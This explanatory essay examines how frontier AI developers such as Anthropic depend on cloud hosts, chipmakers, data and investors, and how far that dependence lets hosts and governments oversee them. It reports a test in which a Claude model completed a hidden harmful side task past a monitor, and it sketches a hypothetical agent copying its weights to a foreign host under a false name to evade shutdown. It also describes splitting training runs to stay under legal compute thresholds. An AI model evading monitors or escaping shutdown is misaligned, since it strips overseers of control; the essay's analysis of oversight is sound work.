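# What frontier AI systems depend on, and how much control that gives people

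## What do frontier AI systems depend on, and when does that give anyone control?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides how to release it. Developers need many things they do not make themselves: specialised computer chips, data centres to house them, text and images to train the model on, and money from customers and investors. The model often runs in data centres owned by another company, the host.

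These needs matter for oversight, which means people's ability to see what an AI system or its developer is doing and to correct or stop it. Whoever supplies something a developer cannot do without may have leverage, which means the ability to change another party's conduct by withholding something it needs. Some people conclude that frontier AI will stay under human control as long as it depends on human suppliers. Others answer that the dependencies are weakening, that they constrain companies rather than the AI, or that they push developers away from safety.

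### From training to a paying user

Claude Fable 5.2 is a convenient model to follow from start to finish. Its developer, the American company Anthropic, released it on 9 November 2026, two weeks after filing a prospectus for a public sale of shares, in which it had to disclose what it pays for compute and on what terms. (Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that training and running a model take.)

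Training produces the model's weights, a huge set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In the first stage, pretraining, software feeds the model text split into tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. The model predicts the next token, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. This repeats over trillions of tokens. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Anthropic (2026) says it aims to make its recent models effective assistants at this stage, with behaviour that fits the values in Claude's constitution, a document it wrote for the purpose.

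Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images for another Claude model, Opus 5. Anthropic's own crawler gathered some of this from the web, and some came from public collections such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The data also included material licensed from rights holders, private datasets from other companies, chats from users who had agreed to this use, printed texts that Anthropic had acquired, and synthetic data, which AI models produce.

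The chips that do this work include Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic rents most of the chips it uses. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

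The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model, with or without the developer's permission. Running it to get answers or actions is called inference. When a customer sends Fable a question, it goes to a data centre where chips already hold the weights in memory. The chips compute one token of the answer, add it to the input, and repeat until the answer is complete. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a question of 5,000 tokens with an answer of 1,000 costs eight cents. An AI agent, a model that works through a task by taking many actions in a row, may repeat this whole process hundreds of times, and it needs the chips at every step.

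Sales of this kind brought Anthropic $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that roughly 80 per cent came from businesses that pay by use. A large part of the money goes to suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion.

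Losing chips, training material or customers would affect a developer at different speeds. Without chips, Fable would stop answering immediately. Without new training material, the existing model would work as before, because a model has no access to its training data once training is over, as Anthropic explains in its guidance on personal data. The loss would affect later models. Without customers, a developer would have to rely on its savings. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counted $131 billion in savings for Anthropic.

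### The hopeful argument

The case for optimism starts from the fact that model weights do nothing while they sit in storage, so it doesn't require AI systems to behave well or developers to be wise. *Big AI* (van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari, 2024) argues, against claims that AI is becoming "open", that AI relies on computing resources for its continuing operation as well as its initial training. An AI system that went astray would therefore need continuous access to somebody's chips. At the frontier, those chips are in large buildings with known addresses and enormous power bills, and the owners answer to courts and regulators. To improve, the system would need still more, including new material from people and revenue from customers who can take their business elsewhere.

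Overseers also seem to have an advantage because a developer needs compute, data and money together, and losing any one of them would stop it. Hosts, data suppliers and customers have different interests, so it would be hard to deceive or buy off all of them at once. These groups would rarely have to act, because a developer that expects its host to cut off its compute for misbehaving has a reason to behave beforehand.

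A developer needs compute and cannot replace it with data, but it may well be able to replace one compute host with another. A host that refuses service stops the developer only if the other hosts also refuse or have no spare capacity. A supplier's control therefore depends on where else the developer could go, as well as on how vital the supply is.

### Power as the other party's dependence

Sociology has had a theory of this since the 1960s. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of treating power as an attribute of a person or group. To say that someone has power is empty, he argued, until one adds over whom. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

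*P*ab = *D*ba

B depends more on A the more it wants the goals that A helps it reach, and less the more easily it can reach them elsewhere, allowing for the drawbacks of the alternatives. Emerson left the exact form of this function to be settled by observation. B's power over A likewise equals A's dependence on B. Equal dependence does not cancel out, so two parties who badly need each other can each strongly influence the other.

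An example with invented numbers shows how alternatives affect a host's power over a developer. Suppose a developer needs 100 units of compute and pays $1 million a month for each. At first it rents all of them from one host, and nobody else has any to spare. Later it spreads the load evenly over four hosts. One way to measure a host's power is by how much compute the developer would still lack a month after that host cut it off.

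| Arrangement | Units lost | Units replaced within a month | Units still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Four hosts, none with spare capacity | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Four hosts, each with 5 units to spare | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Four hosts that all cut the developer off together | 100 | 0 | 100 |

When the other hosts have some spare capacity, going from one host to four reduces each host's power over the developer by nine tenths. Refusing also becomes cheaper, because a sole host gives up $100 million a month by cutting the developer off, while one host of four gives up only $25 million. A host's power still depends on how much the developer needs the missing units, since losing 10 matters less to a company that can postpone experiments than to one that must turn customers away. If the four hosts act together, they have as much power as the sole host had.

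Emerson expected the weaker party in an unequal relation to try to change it, and described four ways to do so. It can care less about what the stronger party provides, find other sources, give the stronger party more reason to value the relation, or deny the stronger party alternatives, usually by forming a coalition, as workers do in a union.

Anthropic's arrangements fit at least two of these. It rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and Forlini describes software, developed over years, that distributes its work among their different chips. It is also starting to lease data centres more directly, through partners that will run them on its behalf. It has also given its hosts strong reasons to keep it as a customer. Over the coming years it must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even for capacity it doesn't use,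 according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

### Five conditions for leverage

Emerson's equation describes potential power. He noted that this power becomes visible only when one party makes a demand that the other would rather resist. A dependency gives leverage for oversight only if the party that holds the supply meets five conditions.

1. The holder can actually withhold the thing. The owner of a website can tell Anthropic's crawler to stay away in future, but cannot pull last year's pages back out of Fable's weights. A shareholder can sell, which does not take back money the company has already raised, and has little chance of outvoting the founders: under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company that they control gets 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. Contracts can create the ability to withhold or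 remove it. SpaceXAI and Anthropic may each cancel their agreements on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027, as Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains.

2. The other party cannot find a substitute in time. This is Emerson's availability with a deadline attached. If SpaceXAI gave notice, Anthropic would have three months to move the work. Its other contracts would help only if they came with machines ready to use, and an interviewee in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* separates capacity under contract from capacity that already has its power and permits. That difference decides whether a developer with four hosts is missing 25 units or 10.

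3. The holder can see when to act. A host knows how much compute a customer uses, which says little about whether the model is doing harm. Even a developer, with a much closer view, can miss things. Anthropic tested whether its models could carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching them. With the model's written reasoning hidden from the monitor, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 per cent of the time on one test. Two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, almost never succeeded when the monitor could read their reasoning.

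4. Acting costs the holder less than it will bear. This follows from the two-way character of dependence. Anthropic expects to be paying SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, and SpaceXAI would put that income at risk by cancelling. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic, so cutting it off would damage their own investments. Customers are in the opposite position. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reported, but the departure of any one of them barely registers.

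5. The holder wants oversight, and not something else. Emerson declined to restrict power to any one field of action. In his example, a person who depends on another for love and respect may follow that other person into crime. A host's power over a developer is just as indifferent to purpose. Anthropic's hosts sell competing AI products, and it warned investors that they could put their own compute needs first. A host that took back its chips for that reason would slow Anthropic down without checking anything Anthropic does.

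All five conditions must hold at the same time, but different parties can meet different ones. A government may want oversight and accept its downsides but have no way to switch off a server. The server's host can switch it off but may not want to. A law that requires the host to act combines the government's will with the host's ability, provided someone can tell when action is needed.

### Restraining a company and restraining an AI

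The dependencies described so far are the developer's. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, has its own needs. While it runs on machines where the developer can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, a host or government with leverage over the developer can press the company to change or stop the model. If the developer has lost that control, pressing the company no longer affects the AI.

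Anthropic at one point withdrew earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). Mythos is the same model as Fable with fewer safeguards, for approved organisations. The government could force the withdrawal because it had leverage over Anthropic. Suppose, hypothetically, that before the order an agent running on the same weights had copied them to a small host abroad, where it rented machines under a false name. Anthropic would shut down every copy on the servers it rents, but the copy abroad would keep running. That copy would not need Anthropic's revenue, shareholders or good standing with the government, so the people who supply those things would have no power over it. The new host would have power over it, but only if the host noticed it.

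In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. That rating covers much more than escapes and gives no probability for the scenario above.

Someone can have leverage over an AI without having leverage over its developer. A host that would never cut off a customer worth $3.1 billion a month loses almost nothing by closing a small account that a runaway copy of an AI is using under a false name, and it has good reason to do so. The hard parts are finding the copy and stopping it before it moves to another host. Only a self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and copy themselves without human labour, would escape this kind of leverage entirely, because on Emerson's account nobody has power over a party that depends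 on no one.

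## Who hosts frontier models, and how easily could a developer change host?

A host has power over a developer only if the developer rents computing from it. Some of the largest developers own the buildings and chips that their models run on, so no outside company could stop those models by closing an account. The table shows the hosting arrangements of six developers. The Chinese example is Alibaba, which is both a leading developer and a large cloud company.

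| Developer | Main hosts | Owns or rents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX | Rents nearly everything |
| OpenAI (GPT) | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave | Rents most of its capacity |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | Google | Owns, and rents some extra from SpaceX |
| Meta (Muse) | Meta | Owns most, and rents extra from cloud companies |
| xAI (Grok) | SpaceX, its parent company | Owns, and rents out capacity to rivals |
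| Alibaba (Qwen) | Alibaba Cloud | Owns |

A developer that owns a data centre can also host a rival there. In its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX described training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre while renting out capacity there to Anthropic.

A company that owns data centres may still need to rent more capacity. Google is renting about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX until June 2029, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). Kowalski (2026) reports in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* that Google can end the deal on 90 days' notice from 2027. If SpaceX took the chips back, Google would have less spare capacity, but Gemini would keep running in Google's own data centres.

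Microsoft's power over OpenAI fell as OpenAI added other hosts, although OpenAI never left Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, and then kept a right of first refusal over new capacity until October of that year. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had signed large contracts with Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, and had also promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft.

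### What Anthropic has signed

The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale contains the most detailed public account of how a developer rents compute. Sean describes Anthropic's terms with the three big cloud companies. The SpaceX terms below come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), and the size of the chip leases comes from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

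| Supplier | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, and Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel for a breach, or cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
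| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | $161.2 billion | Five years | Broadcom accepts notes in place of some of the rent |

These terms make it easy to add a host and expensive to drop one. If Anthropic moved everything out of Amazon's data centres at the end of 2027, it would still owe Amazon about $92 billion for capacity it no longer used, assuming the minimum is spread evenly over the ten years.

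Press reports give very different totals for these commitments because they count different things. Kahn's $475 billion covers cloud purchases, and adding chip leases raises the total to as much as $750 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also arrived at $750 billion, using a draft of the prospectus, but included up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation. Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion combines $417 billion of signed deals with an estimate for compute that Anthropic expects to use from 2028 to 2031. Downing's (2026) $800 billion, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, covers contracts for Google's TPUs and for graphics processors.

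The amended prospectus is a better guide than any of these. On 2 November Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, and on 10 November it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of this is for compute and related infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and the last payments are due in 2045. The total omits some estimated compute payments, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) put at $150 billion to $175 billion.

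Some of the capacity may never arrive. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in deals that someone can still terminate or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding finance, premises or regulatory approval. If Lambda, a smaller cloud company, fails to secure the lease on its facility, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends.

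Anthropic's plan to lease data centres more directly, which it calls Anthropic Direct, would make it less reliant on hosts that compete with it. Anthropic commits to buildings early and chips later, so that each building can use whichever chips are available when it is ready. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first building opened this year and that some of the power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years. Anthropic would still have hosts, but they would be companies such as Fluidstack, which does not sell a frontier model of its own.

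### Hosts that are also shareholders and lenders

Amazon has more at stake in Anthropic as an investor than as a host. At the end of September, it valued its holding at $238.7 billion. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that this is more than twice the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Amazon. Convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, made up $146.2 billion of the holding. If cutting Anthropic off reduced the value of the holding by only a tenth, Amazon would lose about $24 billion, more than two years of average payments under the hosting contract. It would also lose sales, because it offers Claude to its own cloud customers and collects a fee from Anthropic.

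The hosting income alone would do little to deter the big cloud companies from cutting off a developer. Cape Fear Advisors put the yearly value of each contract at 1.5 per cent of total revenue for Amazon, 2.1 per cent for Microsoft, 4.1 per cent for Google's parent, Alphabet, and 63 per cent for SpaceX. Amazon has reason to keep Anthropic running because it has invested in the company, while SpaceX's reason is the hosting income.

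The cloud companies' investments give them almost no formal say in how Anthropic behaves. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock, held mainly by strategic business partners, that carries no votes except where the law requires them. Amazon's stake is capped at 12 per cent and Google's at 14.99 per cent.

Lending also gives a supplier a reason to keep serving a developer. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Broadcom needs Anthropic to stay in business long enough to repay the debt,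 so withholding chips would put Broadcom's own money at risk.

Google and Amazon have attached conditions to money they have not yet paid Anthropic. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends on the delivery of capacity. The companies redacted much of the detail, but the conditions that Rijo describes concern chips and sales. Google and Amazon can use these conditions to press Anthropic to grow, but there is no obvious way to use them to press for more care.

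### What the loss of one host would mean

SpaceX is the host most likely to leave, because its contracts are the easiest to end and Elon Musk has said he may want the chips for other uses. He wrote that the short term was SpaceX's idea, "as I thought we might need the compute back at some point" (Stocktwits, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, one agreement would end in early April 2027 and the other at the end of May.

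Anthropic does not publish how much of its compute comes from each host, but the accounts allow a rough estimate. In the third quarter of 2026, one customer supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5.0 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, relays a Bloomberg report that this customer was Anthropic. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure that quarter was $9.9 billion, so SpaceX accounted for about half of it.

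SpaceX's share of the actual capacity was probably smaller. Anthropic reported that it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the same quarter, and that this cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. It did not name the seller, but the amount is close to SpaceX's figure. If the short-term compute cost one and a half times as much per unit, it made up about 41 per cent of Anthropic's capacity, and if it cost twice as much, about 34 per cent. SpaceX's share may have grown since, because Anthropic's monthly payment to it averaged about $1.7 billion in the third quarter and Anthropic expected that to reach $3.1 billion in December.

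Losing a third or more of its compute would probably not force Anthropic to switch Claude off. Most of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on research and development, and by Downing's account it spent less than a third on serving customers. Anthropic could postpone experiments and training runs and move customers' requests to its other hosts. Its software already spreads work over four families of chips, so it could make this move faster than a developer that had built everything around Nvidia's. The loss would mainly delay the next model. An overseer worried about future models might want that delay, but it would do little about a dangerous model already on sale.

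Replacing the capacity would take longer than the three months' notice. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so if it ordered replacements on the day it received notice, it would face a gap of nine to fifteen months. Deliveries already on order would help fill that gap. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic will pay about $45.8 billion under its longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, it was spending at an annual rate of about $19 billion on compute, excluding short-term capacity. But Anthropic ordered the extra capacity for growth, so using it to replace SpaceX's chips would leave less for that purpose.

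SpaceX would lose Anthropic's rent until it found another use for the chips. It told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that this would be easy, given the shortage of compute for frontier AI. The same shortage also strengthens SpaceX's position by making it hard for Anthropic to find a new host. If there were a glut instead, Anthropic could move quickly, and SpaceX would have idle chips and much less revenue.

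If SpaceX withdrew, Anthropic would save the rent and might not mind the loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the company's third-quarter loss to expensive short-term capacity. Anthropic plans to replace such capacity with cheaper long-term compute as its own data centres open, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop SpaceX first. A threat by SpaceX to withdraw would therefore carry more weight in spring 2027 than a year or two later, when Anthropic may be about to leave anyway.

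Losing Amazon would be harder for Anthropic to absorb. In a funding statement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic called Amazon's cloud division its "primary cloud provider and training partner" and said it had agreed to take up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon. Much of Amazon's capacity consists of its own Trainium chips, which other hosts have rarely offered, so Anthropic would have to find capacity elsewhere and adapt its work to different hardware. If Amazon broke the contract and did not fix the breach, Anthropic could cancel, and Amazon would lose what remained of the $110 billion and damage its own investment. Each company could do the other great harm, which is a reason to expect them to settle a dispute long before either tried.

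### Further up the chain

A developer that changes host still depends on the companies that supply all the hosts. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips made up more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's chips supplying much of the rest. The large cloud companies began to design their own chips partly to hedge against Nvidia's dominance, as Fortune's *Anthropic Plows Toward an IPO* (2025) noted when Amazon launched its Trainium3 system. Nvidia also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it too has a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

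Most of these designers own no chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced AI chips, that foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. The market research firm TrendForce estimated that TSMC took about 71 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and its share of the most advanced chips is even higher. TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Anthropic can use all four companies' chips, which protects it in a dispute with any one of them but would do little to protect it if TSMC stopped production.

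TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on a chip. No other machine on the market could replace them in TSMC's most advanced production lines, and developing one would take years.

ASML has enormous power by Emerson's definition, since nobody can get its product elsewhere. But it would be difficult for ASML to use that power on a single developer, because it sells to chipmakers, whose chips go to many designers, hosts and developers. If it stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it has, and chips already in data centres would run for years. A host can single out one customer and act within months, although the customer may find another host. Nvidia and TSMC are in between. Nvidia could refuse to sell to a particular host, and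 TSMC could refuse a particular designer's orders, but either refusal would also affect every other developer that relies on those chips.

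## What can a cloud host or chip supplier see and stop?

Knowing when to cut off a customer is harder for a cloud host than doing it, because the host can monitor its machines closely but sees very little of what customers do with them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that hosts could still see enough to help governments enforce rules on frontier AI. Governments already use other companies this way, requiring banks to look out for money laundering and airlines to check who boards.

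Under this proposal, a host would protect the models on its machines from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, verify what customers tell it about themselves and their work, and limit or deny access to compute for customers who break the rules. It would keep most of its records to itself, but would report to a regulator after a violation, in response to a lawful request, or when a customer began a very large training run.

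The other three jobs depend on preventing theft, because a thief can run stolen weights on machines whose owner has no dealings with the developer. Hosts already provide guards, firewalls and up-to-date firmware. Heim and colleagues thought these measures were adequate against opportunistic thieves if the customer also takes care, but almost certainly inadequate against hackers who work for a state.

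### Checking who the customer is

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud hosts verify the identity of anyone who rents more than a set amount of compute, as banks do in their "know your customer" checks. Hosts would also keep records and report any of these customers who matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over export bans on chips, because a host can stop serving a customer at any time, unlike a seller, who cannot take back a chip once it has gone abroad.

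Hosts already hold customers' names, billing addresses, card details and the internet addresses they connect from, but a determined customer can fake much of this. Heim and colleagues therefore suggested that hosts adopt the stricter check banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company and its ultimate owners. Such checks are expensive, but a host would need them only for the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

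A scheme that starts at the scale of frontier training would miss a runaway copy of an AI that rented machines under a false name. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy takes far fewer, so the runaway copy would look like any other small customer. Egan and Heim mention this danger in a footnote about a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks compute to copy itself. They want hosts to make sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. To do that, hosts would have to check small customers too, which would mean more paperwork and less privacy for many harmless people. How well the checks worked would depend on the hosts' ability to spot forged identities.

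### Telling training from other work

Once a host knows who its customer is, it can try to work out what kind of job the customer is running. Heim and colleagues interviewed six hosts and read the privacy policies of large and small ones to find out what information hosts have.

| Information | Does the host already have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
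| Number of chips rented, and for how long | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Power use, and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably by making the work slower |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some hosts do | Partly, probably by making the work slower |
| Code, training data and settings | No | The host does not normally look |

A large pretraining run leaves a recognisable pattern in the middle rows. Tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchanging data with each other in regular patterns and sending little to the outside world. A model that serves customers has much more outside traffic because it receives questions and sends out answers.

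Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite programs that sorted AI jobs into ten kinds with 95 per cent accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT. They also give reasons to expect worse results in a commercial data centre. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and none of the jobs was disguised as something else.

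Even 95 per cent accuracy may be too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host runs 1,000 large jobs, and that ten of them are frontier training runs that customers have failed to declare. A program that is right 95 per cent of the time would catch nine or ten of these but wrongly flag about 50 others, so about five out of six flags would be false. If the host reported every flag straight to a regulator, it would soon lose customers. Heim and colleagues sketch a procedure in which the customer first declares what it will use the chips for, the software compares the job with the declaration, and the host looks further into doubtful cases.

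### Counting the compute

Measuring how much work a customer does is easier than finding out what kind of work it is. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. In its simplest form it needs four numbers:

total operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

An operation is a single multiplication or addition. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves, which is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data. The host knows from its bills how many chips a customer used and for how long, and it knows the peak speed from the manufacturer. It can assume a typical value for utilisation or measure the real one with counters built into the chips.

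Take a developer that rents 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and runs at 40 per cent utilisation. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

If the true utilisation was 30 or 50 per cent instead of the host's guess, the total would be 2.3 or 3.9 × 10^26 operations. An error of that size makes little difference when checking against the legal thresholds, which are a factor of ten apart. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the cluster in the example would pass that mark in three days. California's law on frontier developers has a threshold of 10^26, which the cluster would pass in 29 days. A 2023 US executive order also used 10^26, but President Trump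 revoked it in January 2025. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching 10^26 in 90 days would take about 60,000 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation. That number of chips seems too high, since the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^26 for a cluster of that size.

The European and Californian thresholds put duties on developers, who count their own computing use. A host's bill would give regulators a second figure to compare with the developer's.

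The host cannot tell from the total alone how the developer divided up the computation. Suppose the developer in the example says that it trained ten models with 3.1 × 10^25 operations each, all below the Californian threshold. A single run of 3.1 × 10^26 operations would produce the same total. To tell which happened, the host would have to look at the traffic between machines. Ten separate runs would appear as ten groups of chips, with little traffic between the groups.

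A developer could also spread one run over several hosts. If it trained for 22.5 days on 100,000 chips at each of four hosts in turn, moving the partly trained weights from one to the next, each host would count about 7.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below 10^26. Heim and colleagues propose that hosts record the rate of work as well as the total, because 100,000 chips running at full capacity are conspicuous even for three weeks. They also propose that hosts report in a standard form, so that someone can add up the totals. Anthropic uses four large hosts and has a legitimate reason to move work between them, and no single host could calculate the total for a run split this way.

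### What stays hidden

Hosts do not normally look at customers' code or data. Their contracts allow it only with the customer's permission, to keep the machines working, or when the law requires it. Customers can encrypt the data they store and send, and newer chips can also protect data during processing, which is called confidential computing. The host of an encrypted job can still see the chips used, the hours they run, the power they draw and the network traffic, but it cannot read users' questions to the model or its answers.

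Purpose is even harder to observe. A laboratory that uses a model to design a vaccine and a group that uses the same model to design a pathogen might rent the same type of machines for the same number of hours, and their electricity use would not reveal either one's purpose. An AI agent pursuing a goal its developer never intended would look to the host like ordinary inference. Hosts can see that a large computation is running, but they must rely on others to find out whether it is dangerous. Of the five conditions for leverage, they are therefore weakest on the ability to see when to act.

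Confidential computing could remove part of this difficulty, even though it is mainly used to hide customers' work from the host. The shielded part of a chip can issue a signed statement that a particular program ran on particular data. A developer could use this to prove to its host or a regulator that it ran a particular safety test on a particular model, without revealing the model. In 2024 Heim and colleagues described such methods as promising but not yet proven in commercial use.

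A host's limited view of what its customers run also limits what it can stop. It can easily close an account, but according to the same assessment, in 2024 it could not switch off one model and leave the customer's other work running without inspecting the customer's code or data. If Amazon had been worried about one version of Claude, it could have either asked Anthropic to withdraw it or cut off everything Anthropic ran on its machines. Amazon would have hesitated to cut everything off, given the size of its investment in Anthropic.

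### Progress that the count misses

Compute accounting helps oversight only if large amounts of compute indicate powerful models. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that this link was weakening. For several years, developers had improved their models mainly by pretraining them with more compute and data. Regulators could therefore tell who was building the most capable models by watching who bought the chips, and could roughly predict how capable the next model would be from the compute and data used to train it.

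By early 2025, leading developers were reportedly disappointed with their largest pretraining runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Capabilities kept improving anyway, largely through "reasoning" models, which do more computing at inference by working through a problem before they answer. Caputo concluded that a model could stay below a training threshold and still become dangerous through what its developer did afterwards. Caputo also concluded that if pretraining stopped yielding much, more companies would catch up with the leaders. Regulators would then have to watch many developers instead of a few, and limits on chip exports would become less effective.

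The AI Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, and Caputo thought regulators would have to read this wording very broadly to cover reasoning models. The Act's preamble partly supports a broad reading, because it includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data before release. It does not include the compute a model uses to answer questions after release.

The best reply to Caputo's argument appears in the same essay. The newer methods also need a great deal of compute, because long reasoning uses chips at inference, making synthetic data uses them too, and automating AI research would as well. Later events, such as Anthropic's large compute contracts, support this reply. Developers have not found a way to reach the frontier without large data centres, so anyone who counts chips can still identify the leaders.

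The reply works less well for the companies behind them. Caputo notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reproduced the main advance of OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. A developer that copies an idea can skip much of the experimenting that led to it, so it needs less compute than the original developer. If it also releases the weights, users can run the model without renting from any large host.

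Caputo suggested that regulators count all the compute that a model uses, including inference. Cloud companies would report any user whose inference on a model took far more compute than training it had, unless that user was authorised or trusted. But heavy inference can be a sign of popularity as well as danger. If the 100,000 chips in the earlier example served customers for another 90 days at the same utilisation, they would use as much compute as the training run did. Hosts would therefore have to learn what the compute was for, which Caputo accepted would be more intrusive than counting training runs. The proposal might also fail if dangerous uses do not need unusual amounts of compute.

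### What the law requires of hosts

Hosts have long had other legal duties, such as reporting images of child sexual abuse and protecting personal data. The first American attempt to add duties about AI was the executive order of 2023, which told hosts to report foreign customers who trained very large models and told domestic developers to report their own training runs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules that would require American hosts to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the identity checks to large domestic customers, since a dangerous model might well come from an American company. When the order was revoked in January 2025, its reporting requirement for large training runs ended.

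In June 2026, two members of Congress proposed a gentler measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). Reporting would be voluntary, so a host could stay silent to keep a good customer.

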